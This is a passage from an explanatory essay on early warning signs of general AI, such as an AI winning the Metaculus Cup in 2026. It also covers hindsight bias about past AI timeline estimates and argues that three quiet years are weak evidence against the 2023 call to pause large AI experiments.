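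One warning sign that researchers suggested to the White House in 2016 was a single method handling tasks that had required several. Language models now fit that description quite well. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, these programs use the same kind of models as the rest of the AI boom and were not built only to forecast.

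Obama's plan to watch for signs partly worked, because the signs came before any catastrophe and governments noticed them. But he had imagined people seeing general AI approach over three to five decades. ChatGPT came out six years after his interview, and governments then had to write rules while the technology changed every few months.

### Hindsight

In 2015, diplomats heard estimates of 18 months and of 20 to 30 years from people on the same side of the argument, and Nobel laureates backed the longer one. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes it easy to say now that the diplomats should have believed the shorter one.

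The same bias can make a warning look foolish because nothing has gone wrong yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, in hindsight, the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments "seems premature", partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But three years without a disaster are almost no evidence against a warning about an unlikely one. Suppose that in 2023 one person put the chance of a disaster by 2026 at 5%, and another put it at zero. Someone who thought then that the two were equally likely to be right should now give the first a 49% chance of being right, down from 50%.

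Their other argument, which is better, is that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about what AI can do and how it can go wrong, and that a pause would have delayed some of this learning. They also discuss separately how a pause might have given safety researchers time to catch up, but their main model leaves out this benefit.
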